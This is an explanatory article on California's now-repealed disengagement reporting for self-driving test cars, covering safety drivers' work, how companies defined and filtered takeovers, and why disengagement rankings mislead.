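# Disengagement rates in self-driving car testing and the pressure on safety drivers not to take over

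## What a safety driver does and what a disengagement is

Companies test self-driving cars on public streets long before they trust the software to drive alone. During these tests, a safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road, and takes the wheel when the software makes a mistake. For more than a decade, California required every company with a testing permit to report each year how often automated driving had ended because something was going wrong. Each such event is a disengagement, and the disengagement rate is the number per 1,000 miles. A falling rate looked like progress, so companies had a reason to want fewer disengagements, even though many begin when the safety driver decides to be careful. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped this reporting requirement in the rules it announced on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen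 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### Why unfinished software drives on public roads

The equipment under test is called an automated driving system, or ADS. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, defines it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire task of driving on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the surroundings and planning maneuvers, but not choosing the destination. SAE International ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is below Level 3 because the human still does part of the driving. In a test car the ADS does all of the driving, even when a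 person is ready to step in. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the 2026 rules, a car with a supervisor in the seat still counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the car's automated driving system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scanned the street. The software detected objects, tracked them, and classified them as vehicles, bicyclists, pedestrians or other types. It then predicted where each object would go and changed the car's path or speed if they were going to collide. An early error in this sequence carries through to the later steps.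 If the software misclassifies an object, it may predict the wrong path, and the car may then not brake when it should.

Before companies test on public roads, California requires them to test under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, the places where they mean to drive. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry program that publishes voluntary guidance, also recommends starting with computer simulation and closed-track testing. But a test track includes only the situations that somebody thought to stage, and vehicles encounter others on public roads. AVSC recommends that crews go over every new kind of event after a trip and that a separate team review the odd cases they flag. California also requires a company's cars to cover at least 50,000 miles in automated mode with a safety driver on board before the company may apply to test an ordinary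 car with nobody in the driver's seat, and the minimum for heavy trucks is 500,000 miles.

Everyone involved in a test knows that the software will fail during it. The NTSB treated such failures as normal for a developmental system. In its analysis, how dangerous they are depends on the other layers of protection that the company puts around the software. In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on one of those layers, the person in the driver's seat.

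### The job

"Safety driver" is the everyday term. California uses "autonomous vehicle test driver", Uber and the NTSB use "vehicle operator", and SAE International prefers "in-vehicle fallback test driver" in *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020).

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the DMV wrote that a safety driver has to watch the traffic and surroundings, how the car's steering and brakes respond, and how the ADS is reacting to the scene. The last of these has no counterpart in ordinary driving, because people who drive their own cars know whether they intend to stop for the light ahead. A safety driver has to infer it from the car's movements, and waiting to find out leaves less distance to brake. At 45 mph, a car covers 66 feet every second.

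Uber's procedures at the time of the Tempe crash called for the driver to keep both hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. The driver also had to take control in an emergency and report anything unusual through a tablet in the car. AVSC summarizes the job as anticipating failures and controlling the car when they occur. It wants companies to hire people who like new technology but are not "naively confident" in it, and to train them on closed courses where instructors deliberately trigger faults. It says nobody should do this on a public road. In the car, it rules out personal phones, food and any conversation that isn't about operating the vehicle safely, and it suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. For early testing, it recommends a second crew member so that the driver can concentrate on safety.

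*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a paper on the test record of the self-driving company Waymo, says that the company's operators monitor while the car handles navigation, path planning and control, and stay prepared to take over those tasks at a moment's notice. For most of a shift, a safety driver who is doing the job well behaves much like one who is daydreaming.

### Switch-offs, takeovers and disengagements

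Automated driving can end because the system switches itself off. When one of Uber's cars was about to leave the area the company had mapped, the system sounded an alert in advance, and if the driver did nothing, it sounded another and began to slow the car. When a sensor or the data recording failed, the system switched off suddenly and sounded the alert at the same moment. Engineers decide which conditions trigger a switch-off and can revise them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a paper on how to argue that an autonomous system is safe, lists these revisions among the difficulties of using road-test data.

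The driver can also end automated driving. In Uber's cars, the driver could do this by touching the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, or by pushing a red knob on the center console. A takeover is any moment when the safety driver takes control from the ADS, whether or not an alert came first. An ADS that has mistaken a pedestrian for a harmless object may have no broken part and no fault to display, which is a large part of the reason for having a human there.

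Some takeovers prevent a crash. Others are precautionary, meaning that the ADS might have handled the situation safely by itself. Suppose a cyclist near the curb glances over her shoulder, the car has not slowed, and the safety driver brakes. The cyclist may have been about to swing out, undetected by the software. But the software may have been about to brake half a second later, or she may only have been looking at a shop window. The driver cannot know which, and waiting to find out could leave too little time to prevent a crash. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also mentions takeovers prompted only by discomfort or a lack of trust in the software.

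Taking over as a precaution makes the test safer but its results harder to interpret. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explains that when the operator steers away from a hazard, the outcome may differ from the one the same car would have had with nobody on board.

Many takeovers have nothing to do with danger, such as when the test is over or the driver needs a rest. People in the industry often call any switch-off a disengagement, so AVSC avoids the word. California used it more narrowly. Its regulation, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted a switch-off only when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. The disengagement rate depends on this narrower sense, so a disengagement here means a switch-off of the ADS, by the system or the driver, that meets the reporting rule. This includes a sudden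 switch-off by the system after a sensor failure but not a takeover for a lunch break.

### One shift, counted

Suppose an automated driving system drives 200 miles in a shift and the safety driver takes over four times. At mile 30, the car drifts toward a parked truck and the driver steers away. At mile 80, a cyclist glances over her shoulder and the driver brakes. At mile 130, the display warns of a failing camera and the driver takes the wheel. At mile 170, the driver pulls into a parking lot to get coffee.

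The disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the miles that the ADS drove, multiplied by 1,000. If all four takeovers counted, the rate would be 4 ÷ 200 × 1,000, or 20 per 1,000 miles. Companies and journalists often prefer the inverse, miles per disengagement, which here is 200 ÷ 4, or 50. But the coffee stop does not meet the rule, so three is the most that a correct report would contain. Whether the cyclist belongs in it depends on whether safety *required* the driver to brake. The record of the shift can't settle that, because the driver did brake. The same 200 miles can therefore yield quite different figures:

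| Takeovers in the count | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, cyclist, camera, coffee | 4 | 20 | 50 |
| Truck, cyclist, camera | 3 | 15 | 67 |
| Truck, camera | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Camera | 1 | 5 | 200 |

Avoiding one disengagement raises miles per disengagement more for a company with few disengagements than for one that drove the same distance with many. Over 200 miles, going from three disengagements to two raises the figure by about 33 miles, and going from two to one raises it by 100. With no disengagements, the figure is undefined.

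The shift could have ended with two disengagements instead. The company might have judged the cyclist takeover unnecessary and left it out. The driver might have seen the cyclist and waited, and the cyclist might have stayed by the curb. Or the driver might have been looking at a phone and never seen her. In each case, the same software would have a lower disengagement rate than it did with the careful driver. If the driver had also missed the drift toward the truck, and the car had corrected itself in time, the count would have fallen to one.

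The central difficulty with the disengagement rate is that a takeover is both the test's safeguard and the unit for counting the software's failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of how to draw safety conclusions from road tests, rejects the rate as a safety indicator partly for this reason. Human supervision is imperfect, so the data contain false positives (the driver took over unnecessarily) and false negatives (the driver didn't take over but should have). According to the paper, the driver's ability to supervise also changes in complicated ways as the software develops, which makes these errors hard to filter out.

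Failing to take over when necessary is a much more dangerous error than taking over needlessly, because it can kill someone, whereas a needless takeover only loses the engineers a little data. Yet a needless takeover raises the disengagement rate, and a missed one lowers it if no crash follows, so anyone who treats a low rate as the goal is rewarding the more dangerous error.

### Holding back and not seeing

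A safety driver may fail to take over because they see the hazard but hold back, or because they do not see it. Neither case leaves an entry in the mileage log, so the log cannot be used to tell them apart. But they have different causes, and a measure that reduces one may not reduce the other.

Holding back is a matter of incentives. A driver who holds back has noticed a cyclist, for example, and thought about braking, but decides to give the software another second. Some of this waiting is legitimate, because engineers need to see how the ADS finishes a maneuver and cannot do so if the driver takes over at every slight concern. It becomes a problem when the driver waits to avoid the consequences of a needless takeover, such as an awkward conversation with a manager, instead of judging the danger on the road. More breaks or a ban on phones will not help, because this driver is already paying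 attention.

Some safety drivers fail to take over because they aren't paying attention. A driver looking at a phone isn't deciding whether to intervene, so a company that welcomed every takeover still wouldn't get one. The measures that AVSC recommends, such as monitoring the driver's gaze and posture, do address this failure. Monitoring also helps investigators tell afterward whether a driver missed the hazard or saw it and didn't act, because it can show whether the driver was looking at the road.

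Holding back from taking over and failing to pay attention can each make the other more likely. Each time a driver holds back and the car handles the situation, the driver has more reason to think the worry was unfounded, and may eventually see little need to watch the road. Holding back also lengthens the stretches in which the driver has nothing to do, and AVSC warns that drivers already have to stay vigilant for longer as failures grow rarer. Inattention can plausibly lead to hesitation too, because a driver who looks up late does not know how long a cyclist has been there or whether the car has begun to slow. If no crash follows, the failures that an inattentive driver misses also lower the disengagement count, and a manager may judge more attentive drivers against that count.

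## How California counted disengagements

California's count goes back to a 2012 law, Senate Bill 1298, which required the DMV to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles on public roads. The first testing rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to a California Transportation Commission timeline. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that these rules required a driver inside the vehicle. One of them, section 227.46 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements. The DMV amended it in 2018 and renumbered it section 227.50, which remained in place until its repeal in 2026.

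### What companies had to keep and file

A company had to keep data on its disengagements from the day it received a testing permit. By January 1 each year, it sent the DMV a summary covering the twelve months to November 30. The first report instead covered the period from the permit date to November 30 of the following year, so a company that got its permit in January 2018 had nearly two years before its first report was due.

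When it released the reports for 2018, the California DMV counted 62 companies with permits to test with a safety driver. In its press release *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog found only 28 that had tested on public roads and reported disengagement numbers. Companies that had received their permits during 2018 did not yet have to file.

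For each disengagement it reported, a company had to give the type of road, from interstate to parking facility, and state whether a driver was on board. It had to say whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended automated driving, and describe the cause in language that a non-technical person could understand. The report also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode on public roads each month. The official form (California DMV, 2020) shows each vehicle's annual total of disengagements next to its monthly mileage. Readers could use these figures to calculate a disengagement rate, although the regulation did not require companies to report one.

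The 2014 version also required reports to include the time between a warning to the driver and the moment the driver took control. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) gave an average of 0.90 seconds. This average covered only failures that the car had detected and announced. It did not measure how long drivers took to catch errors that set off no alarm, which is the harder part of the job. The later text omits the requirement, and the California Code of Regulations records no substantive amendment except the one in 2018, so that revision removed the only number in the reports that described the driver's performance.

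### The two halves of the definition

Under section 227.50, switching off the self-driving mode counted as a disengagement only when a failure of the technology was detected or when "safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take control immediately.

The section did not define "failure." The failure half of the rule had no condition about danger, so a strict reader would count every fault that led to a switch-off. Waymo took the word to mean an issue that might affect safe operation, such as a broken wire between the main and backup systems, odd readings of the car's acceleration or position, or anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. Its cars also handed control back on many other occasions, including for minor anomalies, and the company did not class these as failures. The count therefore depended on where engineers drew the line between a failure and an anomaly.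 Detected failures made up four-fifths of the company's reported rate in its 2015 report and about a third in 2016.

Under the other half, a driver's takeover counted only if it concerned safety, was necessary, and was immediate. Taking the wheel because the ride was jerky did not meet the first condition. Necessity was harder to judge, as with the cyclist in the example shift, because the regulation did not specify whether to go by what the driver knew or by what would have happened without the takeover. It left the decision to the company, and section 227.50 contained no procedure for outsiders to check that decision.

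The California DMV described the rule in two incompatible ways. When it adopted the definition, it said in a passage Waymo quotes that the wording would ensure that companies were "not reporting each common or routine disengagement." In its reasons for the 2026 rules, it wrote that the former section had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." The text fits the earlier explanation much better, because the word "requires" would be redundant if every precaution counted. Still, it is hard to fault a company for reading the rule broadly when the agency that collected the reports did so too.

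### How Google and Waymo sorted their takeovers

Google turned its self-driving project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In the report it filed that month, Waymo was unusually open about what it left out. Its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. The switch-offs numbered "in the many thousands" a year, and Waymo considered the vast majority routine and unrelated to safety. It reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles. Even if "many thousands" meant only 5,000, the report would cover about 2.5 percent of the switch-offs.

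Most of the rest were presumably events that don't belong in a safety report, such as the end of a trip. But Waymo also told its drivers to take control if they had any doubt that continuing was safe, and to do so for comfort or to smooth the flow of traffic. This instruction was far broader than the state's definition, so somebody had to decide afterward which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

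Waymo relied partly on simulation to pick out events with "safety significance." When a driver took over, the car recorded the circumstances and flagged them for review, and the driver could add comments. Engineers could then replay the event in a simulator without the takeover to predict what the car would have done and where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles would have gone. The simulator could also generate thousands of variations in which the road users moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles.

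The report describes this process when discussing takeovers required for safe operation, which implies that Waymo used the simulator to help decide which takeovers to count. But it does not specify whether a simulated near miss was enough, or how many variations had to end badly. The causes Waymo listed do not clarify this much either. The most common in 2016 were "software discrepancy," with 51 entries, "unwanted maneuver," with 30, and "perception discrepancy," with 20. A perception discrepancy could mean that the car never detected a pedestrian or that it mistook a plastic bag for a rock.

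There is a good case for this kind of filtering, because a replay is meant to separate the software's performance from the drivers' caution. It may also protect careful drivers, since managers have less reason to complain about a needless takeover if it isn't counted in the public figure. Waymo wrote that it did not aim to minimize disengagements during testing, and its instruction to drivers to take over when in doubt is consistent with that.

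But the replay relies on the company's own model of how people behave in traffic. The review Waymo describes also starts from takeovers, so even with a better simulator it could discard needless ones but could not add those that a driver held back from or missed.

### Ten takeovers, two reports

Suppose two companies test identical software with equally careful drivers. Each covers 5,000 miles in autonomous mode and has the same ten takeovers, all without an alarm from the software. In four, the car drifts toward a parked vehicle; in three, a cyclist or pedestrian seems about to enter the road; in two, the car brakes late behind a line of traffic; and in one, it has not yet slowed for a red light.

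The first company reports all ten because a trained driver judged each takeover necessary at the time. The second simulates each case without the driver taking over. The car hits something or runs the light in three of the simulations, so the company reports those three. If it also ran variations of each simulation and counted any case that ended badly in, say, one variation out of a hundred, it might have to report two more.

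| What the company files | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten takeovers | 10 | 2.0 | 500 |
| Those that end badly in the replay or in 1% of variations | 5 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Those that end badly in the replay | 3 | 0.6 | 1,667 |

The second company's cars appear to go more than three times as far between disengagements, although the same things happened on the road. Its count of three may also be wrong. If the simulated pedestrian in one of the seven discarded cases waited at the curb, but the real one was about to step out, the correct count would be four, and neither the company nor the DMV could find out.

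The two filing practices also affect cautious drivers differently. If drivers became more nervous and made ten more needless takeovers at each company, the first company's rate would double to 4.0 per 1,000 miles. The second company's would stay at 0.6, provided that its simulator recognized all ten as needless. Whether the rule penalized a careful driver therefore depended on what the driver's employer chose to file.

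### The revision of 2018

In March 2017 the DMV proposed amendments that would have required companies to state whether each disengagement was safety-related or a planned test, and what type of incident the takeover had prevented.

Several companies, including Waymo, Ford, Uber, Toyota and Tesla, asked for changes to the draft rules (Fortune, 2017). Apple, which was developing its own automated driving technology, complained in a letter to the DMV that the reporting rule contained "several subjective elements" and that inconsistent reports had led to confusing media coverage (Apple, 2017). Apple wanted to define a disengagement as an unexpected event or failure that requires the safety driver to take control to prevent a crash or traffic violation. Under this definition, companies would not report planned tests, the end of an experiment, software faults that did not affect safety, or situations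 that drivers had instructions to handle themselves, such as construction zones.

Apple also wanted to exclude "discretionary decisions made by the safety driver." Its example was a driver who perceives that another vehicle is approaching too quickly and takes over. Such a takeover might have prevented a crash. To exclude it with confidence, a company would have to know that the other vehicle would have slowed down or missed. Yet in the same letter Apple asked the DMV to drop the question about the type of incident prevented, because it "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred." The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Apple's own definition, because nobody can say whether a takeover prevented a crash without speculating about what would have happened if the driver had waited.

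The California DMV kept the two-part definition. In its reasons for the final version, it reported deleting the question about what incident a disengagement had prevented and the label that would have separated safety-related disengagements from planned tests. It also removed an existing question about whether a disengagement resulted from a planned test. Little was lost with that question, since Waymo had answered in 2016 that all its disengagements occurred during planned testing. The other two deletions mattered more, because the later reports showed that a test driver had ended automated driving, but readers had only the company's description to suggest whether the takeover was a precaution or had averted a collision.

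The same revision also covered test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. For these cars, a disengagement meant that the autonomous mode was deactivated because the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. A company with permits for both kinds of testing could file a single report if it made clear which disengagements belonged to which permit. The figures for the two are not comparable, because a driverless car has no safety driver to take over as a precaution. Under the rule's wording, a driverless car that stopped in a traffic lane with its autonomous mode still on had not disengaged.

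During the consultation, one commenter proposed that companies file at least a year of disengagement data from tests with a human backup before they tested without one. The California DMV declined, replying that a one-year report "may not be an appropriate metric for determining safety" because one company might drive only a few miles in that year and another hundreds of thousands. The agency thus had doubts about using the count as evidence of safety eight years before it stopped collecting it.

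### What lay outside the count

California's reports covered test cars on the state's public roads, so they left out Uber's takeovers in Arizona. Consumer Watchdog described California as the only state that required companies to report disengagements publicly. A company could also have tested rough new software in another state and brought it to California once it worked better. Its California figures would then have made its testing record look better than it was. The reports could not show whether any company did this.

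The reporting requirement did not cover driver-assistance systems either. It applied to companies testing autonomous vehicles under a permit, so Tesla customers could take over from the driver-assistance software in their own cars many times a week without any of those takeovers being reported. In the first round of reports, Tesla claimed no disengagements but did not give its mileage, according to the trade magazine Collision Repair, so a rate could not be calculated. Consumer Watchdog noted that Tesla reported no tests in California for 2018.

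The largest gap opened when companies moved from testing to commercial service, which the DMV calls deployment and covers with a separate permit. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a study by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), found that the deployment permit carried no data reporting requirements. Test miles reported to the DMV fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. SFCTA thinks this is likely because Waymo shifted further from testing to deployment. The study also notes that Cruise, another large operator in San Francisco, lost its permits for driverless testing and deployment in late 2023, which may account for part of the drop.

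Self-driving cars were becoming more common on the streets. The same study cites 3,576 trips by autonomous passenger services in San Francisco in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024. A different state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, collects data on these services, but the first reports under its 2025 requirements were heavily redacted after companies asked for confidential treatment.

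Deployment also changed the mix of test miles. A company moves its software into commercial service when it considers it ready, so the miles that leave the count are likely to be among its least troublesome. The statewide disengagement rate could then rise even if no car got worse. Losing those miles matters less for evidence about safety drivers, because many deployed cars have none.

A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have closed this gap by requiring companies to report disengagements in both testing and deployment from July 31, 2025. In September 2025, SFCTA still found no reporting requirement under the DMV's deployment permit.

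## How a falling count came to stand for progress

The California DMV published the companies' reports for 2016 in February 2017. The same day, Waymo's blog post *Accelerating the pace of learning* cited a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 safety-related disengagements per 1,000 miles as evidence of "a marked improvement in our fully self-driving technology." Reportable disengagements had dropped from 341 to 124, although the cars drove 50 percent farther. Waymo credited more capable and mature hardware and software.

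In the same post, Waymo explained that a disengagement occurs when a driver takes manual control. Readers could easily have concluded that its drivers took control 124 times that year, but according to its filing, the self-driving system was switched off many thousands of times.

Most of the improvement also came from a drop in failures that the car itself detected, which are one half of the state's definition of a disengagement. Going by each category's share of the year's total, these failures fell from roughly 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, while takeovers required for safe operation fell from roughly 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo may have fixed a lot of wiring and sensors, or it may have changed which anomalies it counted as failures. Either way, its drivers had to take over for safety only about a fifth less often, even though the overall rate improved fourfold.

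### The league table

Journalists treated the reports as a contest. The headline of WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* is typical. The article also compared Waymo's rate with an estimate that American drivers crash once every 165,000 miles. Counting every disengagement as a crash, it calculated that the best self-driving cars would be about 32 times worse than a human, or 16 times worse after allowing for unreported crashes. A year later, the trade site The Robot Report described Waymo as "leading the pack" and every company except Waymo and Cruise as "in the minor leagues." MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) compared Apple's 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles with Waymo's 0.09.

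The figures for 2019 show what such a ranking contains. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, collected them for the larger companies:

| Company, 2019 | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 0.093 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.154 |
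| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 0.49 |
| Zoox | 67,000 | 36 | 0.54 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 63 | 8.35 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 |

Baidu, the Chinese search company, ranks first in the table, with only six disengagements. Three more would have put it behind Cruise. If Baidu's true rate had been the same as Waymo's, it would have had about eight disengagements over that distance on average, and six or fewer more than a quarter of the time by chance alone. Tesla, which had no disengagements, is not in the table because it drove only 12.2 autonomous miles in California that year, to film a demonstration.

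Waymo's and Lyft's disengagement rates differ about five-hundredfold, but even a difference that large may not reflect the software. Apple's rate fell about a hundredfold between 2018 and 2019, while the company cut its test driving by nine-tenths. Software rarely gets a hundred times better in a year, so Apple probably changed where it drove, what it was testing or what it counted.

### The reports for 2025

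In the latest reports, which cover December 2024 to November 2025, companies logged more than 9 million test miles, about twice as many as the year before (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). The agency added that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies," which it had been telling reporters for years.

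The comparisons came anyway. A press release, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, ranked three companies that together drove about half of those miles:

| Company, 2025 | Test miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
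| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 1.55 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog wrote that Nuro, which supplies the automated driving system for a robotaxi that Uber plans to launch, "was unable to go 700 miles without human intervention." This misreads Nuro's average of one disengagement every 646 miles. If disengagements come at random at that rate, about a third of the stretches between them are longer than 700 miles. The group's stronger point was that the average had fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. Nuro's software may have been worse in 2025, or the company may have begun testing new equipment on harder streets, and the totals fit both explanations.

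Waymo's own series is the best reason to distrust the trend. The figures come from the company's post and from later reports by Consumer Watchdog, The Robot Report, Hawkins and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*:

| Waymo's report for | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.20 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 0.18 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 0.09 | 11,017 |
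| 2019 | 0.076 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 0.033 | 29,945 |
| 2025 | 0.052 | 19,234 |

By this measure Waymo did worse in 2025 than in 2020. In between, it opened a commercial service in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, which it is unlikely to have done if its software was getting worse. When Waymo moved from testing to deployment, the miles it trusted most dropped out of the count, and new vehicles and unfamiliar places presumably make up more of the miles still counted.

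A count of zero disengagements is no more reassuring. Cruise reported none for 2023, according to The Robot Report, and it lost its driverless permits that year.

### What else moves the number

The kind of road matters most. Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles a year on freeways and city streets. In the second year, it halves the disengagement rate on both but moves most of its testing into the city, where it needs the practice.

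| | Freeway miles (rate) | City miles (rate) | Disengagements | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80,000 (0.1) | 20,000 (2.0) | 8 + 40 = 48 | 0.48 |
| Year 2 | 20,000 (0.05) | 80,000 (1.0) | 1 + 80 = 81 | 0.81 |
| Year 3 | 80,000 (0.05) | 20,000 (1.0) | 4 + 20 = 24 | 0.24 |

In year 2 the software gets twice as good, but the company moves its testing downtown and the published disengagement rate rises by 69 percent. In year 3 the engineers leave the software unchanged, the company returns to the freeway, and the rate falls by 70 percent. Heavy rain or a new test city can also raise the rate.

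Companies knew that easier routes produced fewer disengagements. HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point*, written from inside the self-driving truck company Starsky, describes several disengagements one week on a difficult new highway and none the next week on a familiar, easy route. The law firm Fenwick (2020) reported that some people in the industry accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time so that their numbers would look like progress. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told Hawkins he would game the measure by driving "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and doing the real testing somewhere else. None of these sources named a company that had done this.

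The count also depends on the timing of software releases and on individual bugs. A company might try a new, buggy version near its California headquarters while an older version runs smoothly in Arizona, where disengagements aren't included in the count. Aurora traced a quarter of its 142 disengagements in 2019 to one software issue.

The count also depends on how cautious the drivers are. If a company retrains them to brake whenever a cyclist looks over her shoulder, its count can rise the following month with no change in the software. Caution accounts for a larger share of takeovers as the software improves. Suppose drivers make 0.1 needless takeovers and 1.0 necessary ones per 1,000 miles, and the company reports them all, for a rate of 1.1. Software that is ten times better lowers the rate to 0.2. Another tenfold improvement lowers it only to 0.11, and nearly all the remaining takeovers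 are needless. At that point the company can cut its rate substantially only by changing what its drivers do or what it reports.

### Who switched the system off

In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), US Department of Transportation researchers Khan, LeMaster and Najm reviewed all the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023. Drivers initiated 7,279 of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 5,495 of the 6,562 in 2023, an average of 86 percent. In some of these cases, the drivers acted "out of an abundance of caution" because they had instructions to take over if they had any doubt.

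So most of the entries began with a person's judgment. The study gives no figure for how many were precautionary, and one would have been hard to produce because the 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions of what had gone wrong. Companies pasted the same phrases into hundreds of entries. In an earlier year, according to Fenwick, Toyota's research institute described almost all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement."

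The 86 percent also depends heavily on one company. Apple filed about 73 percent of the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023, so the average largely describes Apple's drivers and reporting habits. Early data had the same problem. Khan and colleagues summarize a study of the period from September 2014 to November 2018, in which test cars disengaged 159,840 times, and two companies accounted for about 147,000 of those disengagements. The study excluded the two companies' disengagements because every human-initiated entry among them read "operator takeover." Drivers initiated 75 percent of the 5,731 disengagements it eventually analyzed.

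A statewide rate can therefore swing when a single company arrives, leaves or changes its reporting policy. Khan and colleagues found that each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. They also found that the share of disengagements on city streets fell from about 60 percent in 2022 to 24 percent in 2023.

### The same measure for cars on sale

Similar figures are now published for driver-assistance systems that customers use and must supervise. *买智驾车怎么看安全？* (2026), from the Chinese electric-car news site 第一电动网, tells car buyers to judge safety by the distance a system covers between takeovers that were necessary to prevent an accident. In the site's October 2026 ranking, based on its own tests on difficult city roads, Huawei's system came first with 195.3 kilometers (about 121 miles), ahead of one from Bosch and WeRide with 105.3 and one from Horizon with 83.5.

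When an outsider does the testing, the carmaker can't choose what to report, and testing all the systems on hard roads removes the easiest way to make the figure look better. But someone still has to guess which takeovers prevented an accident, as California left the companies to do.

China's industry ministry summoned about 60 carmakers in April 2025 and gave them a list of words to drop from their advertising, according to *Khoe bền, khoe công nghệ nhưng đây là danh sách từ ngữ*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Soha. The list barred "takeover" for systems that the driver must supervise at all times, because the word implies that the car had been driving and the human was only standing by.

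In the United States, the claims often come from Tesla owners. Richman (2026), in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, reported on one man's Model 3. Even if accurate, a record like this is weak evidence, because Tesla has many customers. If the system needed an intervention once every 5,000 miles on average, the chance of driving 20,000 miles without one would be about 1.8 percent. Among 1,000 owners who drove that far, about 18 would have a perfect record they could show a reporter.

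Even pooled, the owners' records can mislead. In a personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth examined a sharp drop in miles per critical disengagement between two versions of Tesla's software and concluded that the software had not become worse. The early figure came from sparse data, and the later version had reached more drivers in more varied conditions. About 76 percent of the records for that generation of software contained no critical disengagement, which made the average hard to calculate.

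Tesla's own safety report uses a different measure, miles per collision. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* explains that the company attributes a collision to its system if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over by then. Needless takeovers don't lower this figure, and a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last second. But the figure improves when a driver prevents a collision, so it measures the car and the supervisor together and is of little use for judging how the software would do alone.

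### The dispute in 2020

The companies publicly turned against the disengagement rate in early 2020. In January, Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. He compared the urge to take over to a passenger's urge to grab the wheel. He also complained that companies picked demonstration routes without cyclists and pedestrians to keep disengagements down.

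Vogt argued that on sufficiently complicated streets, even a well-trained and attentive driver finds it "nearly impossible" to avoid touching the wheel. If so, a company that tests in the middle of San Francisco will always have some takeovers, however good its software. In GM Authority's *GM Cruise co-founder and CTO Kyle Vogt says it's time for new* (2020), he called the data "really great for giving the public a sense of what's happening on the roads," but he objected to using it to compare companies or to judge whether they were ready.

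Waymo followed in February, on the day the 2019 figures came out. In a tweet quoted by Claims Journal (2020), the company wrote that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver" or distinguish it from competitors. Three years earlier, Waymo had offered the same metric as proof of a marked improvement. Only a year before the tweet, it had published a post about going from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, as Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) noted.

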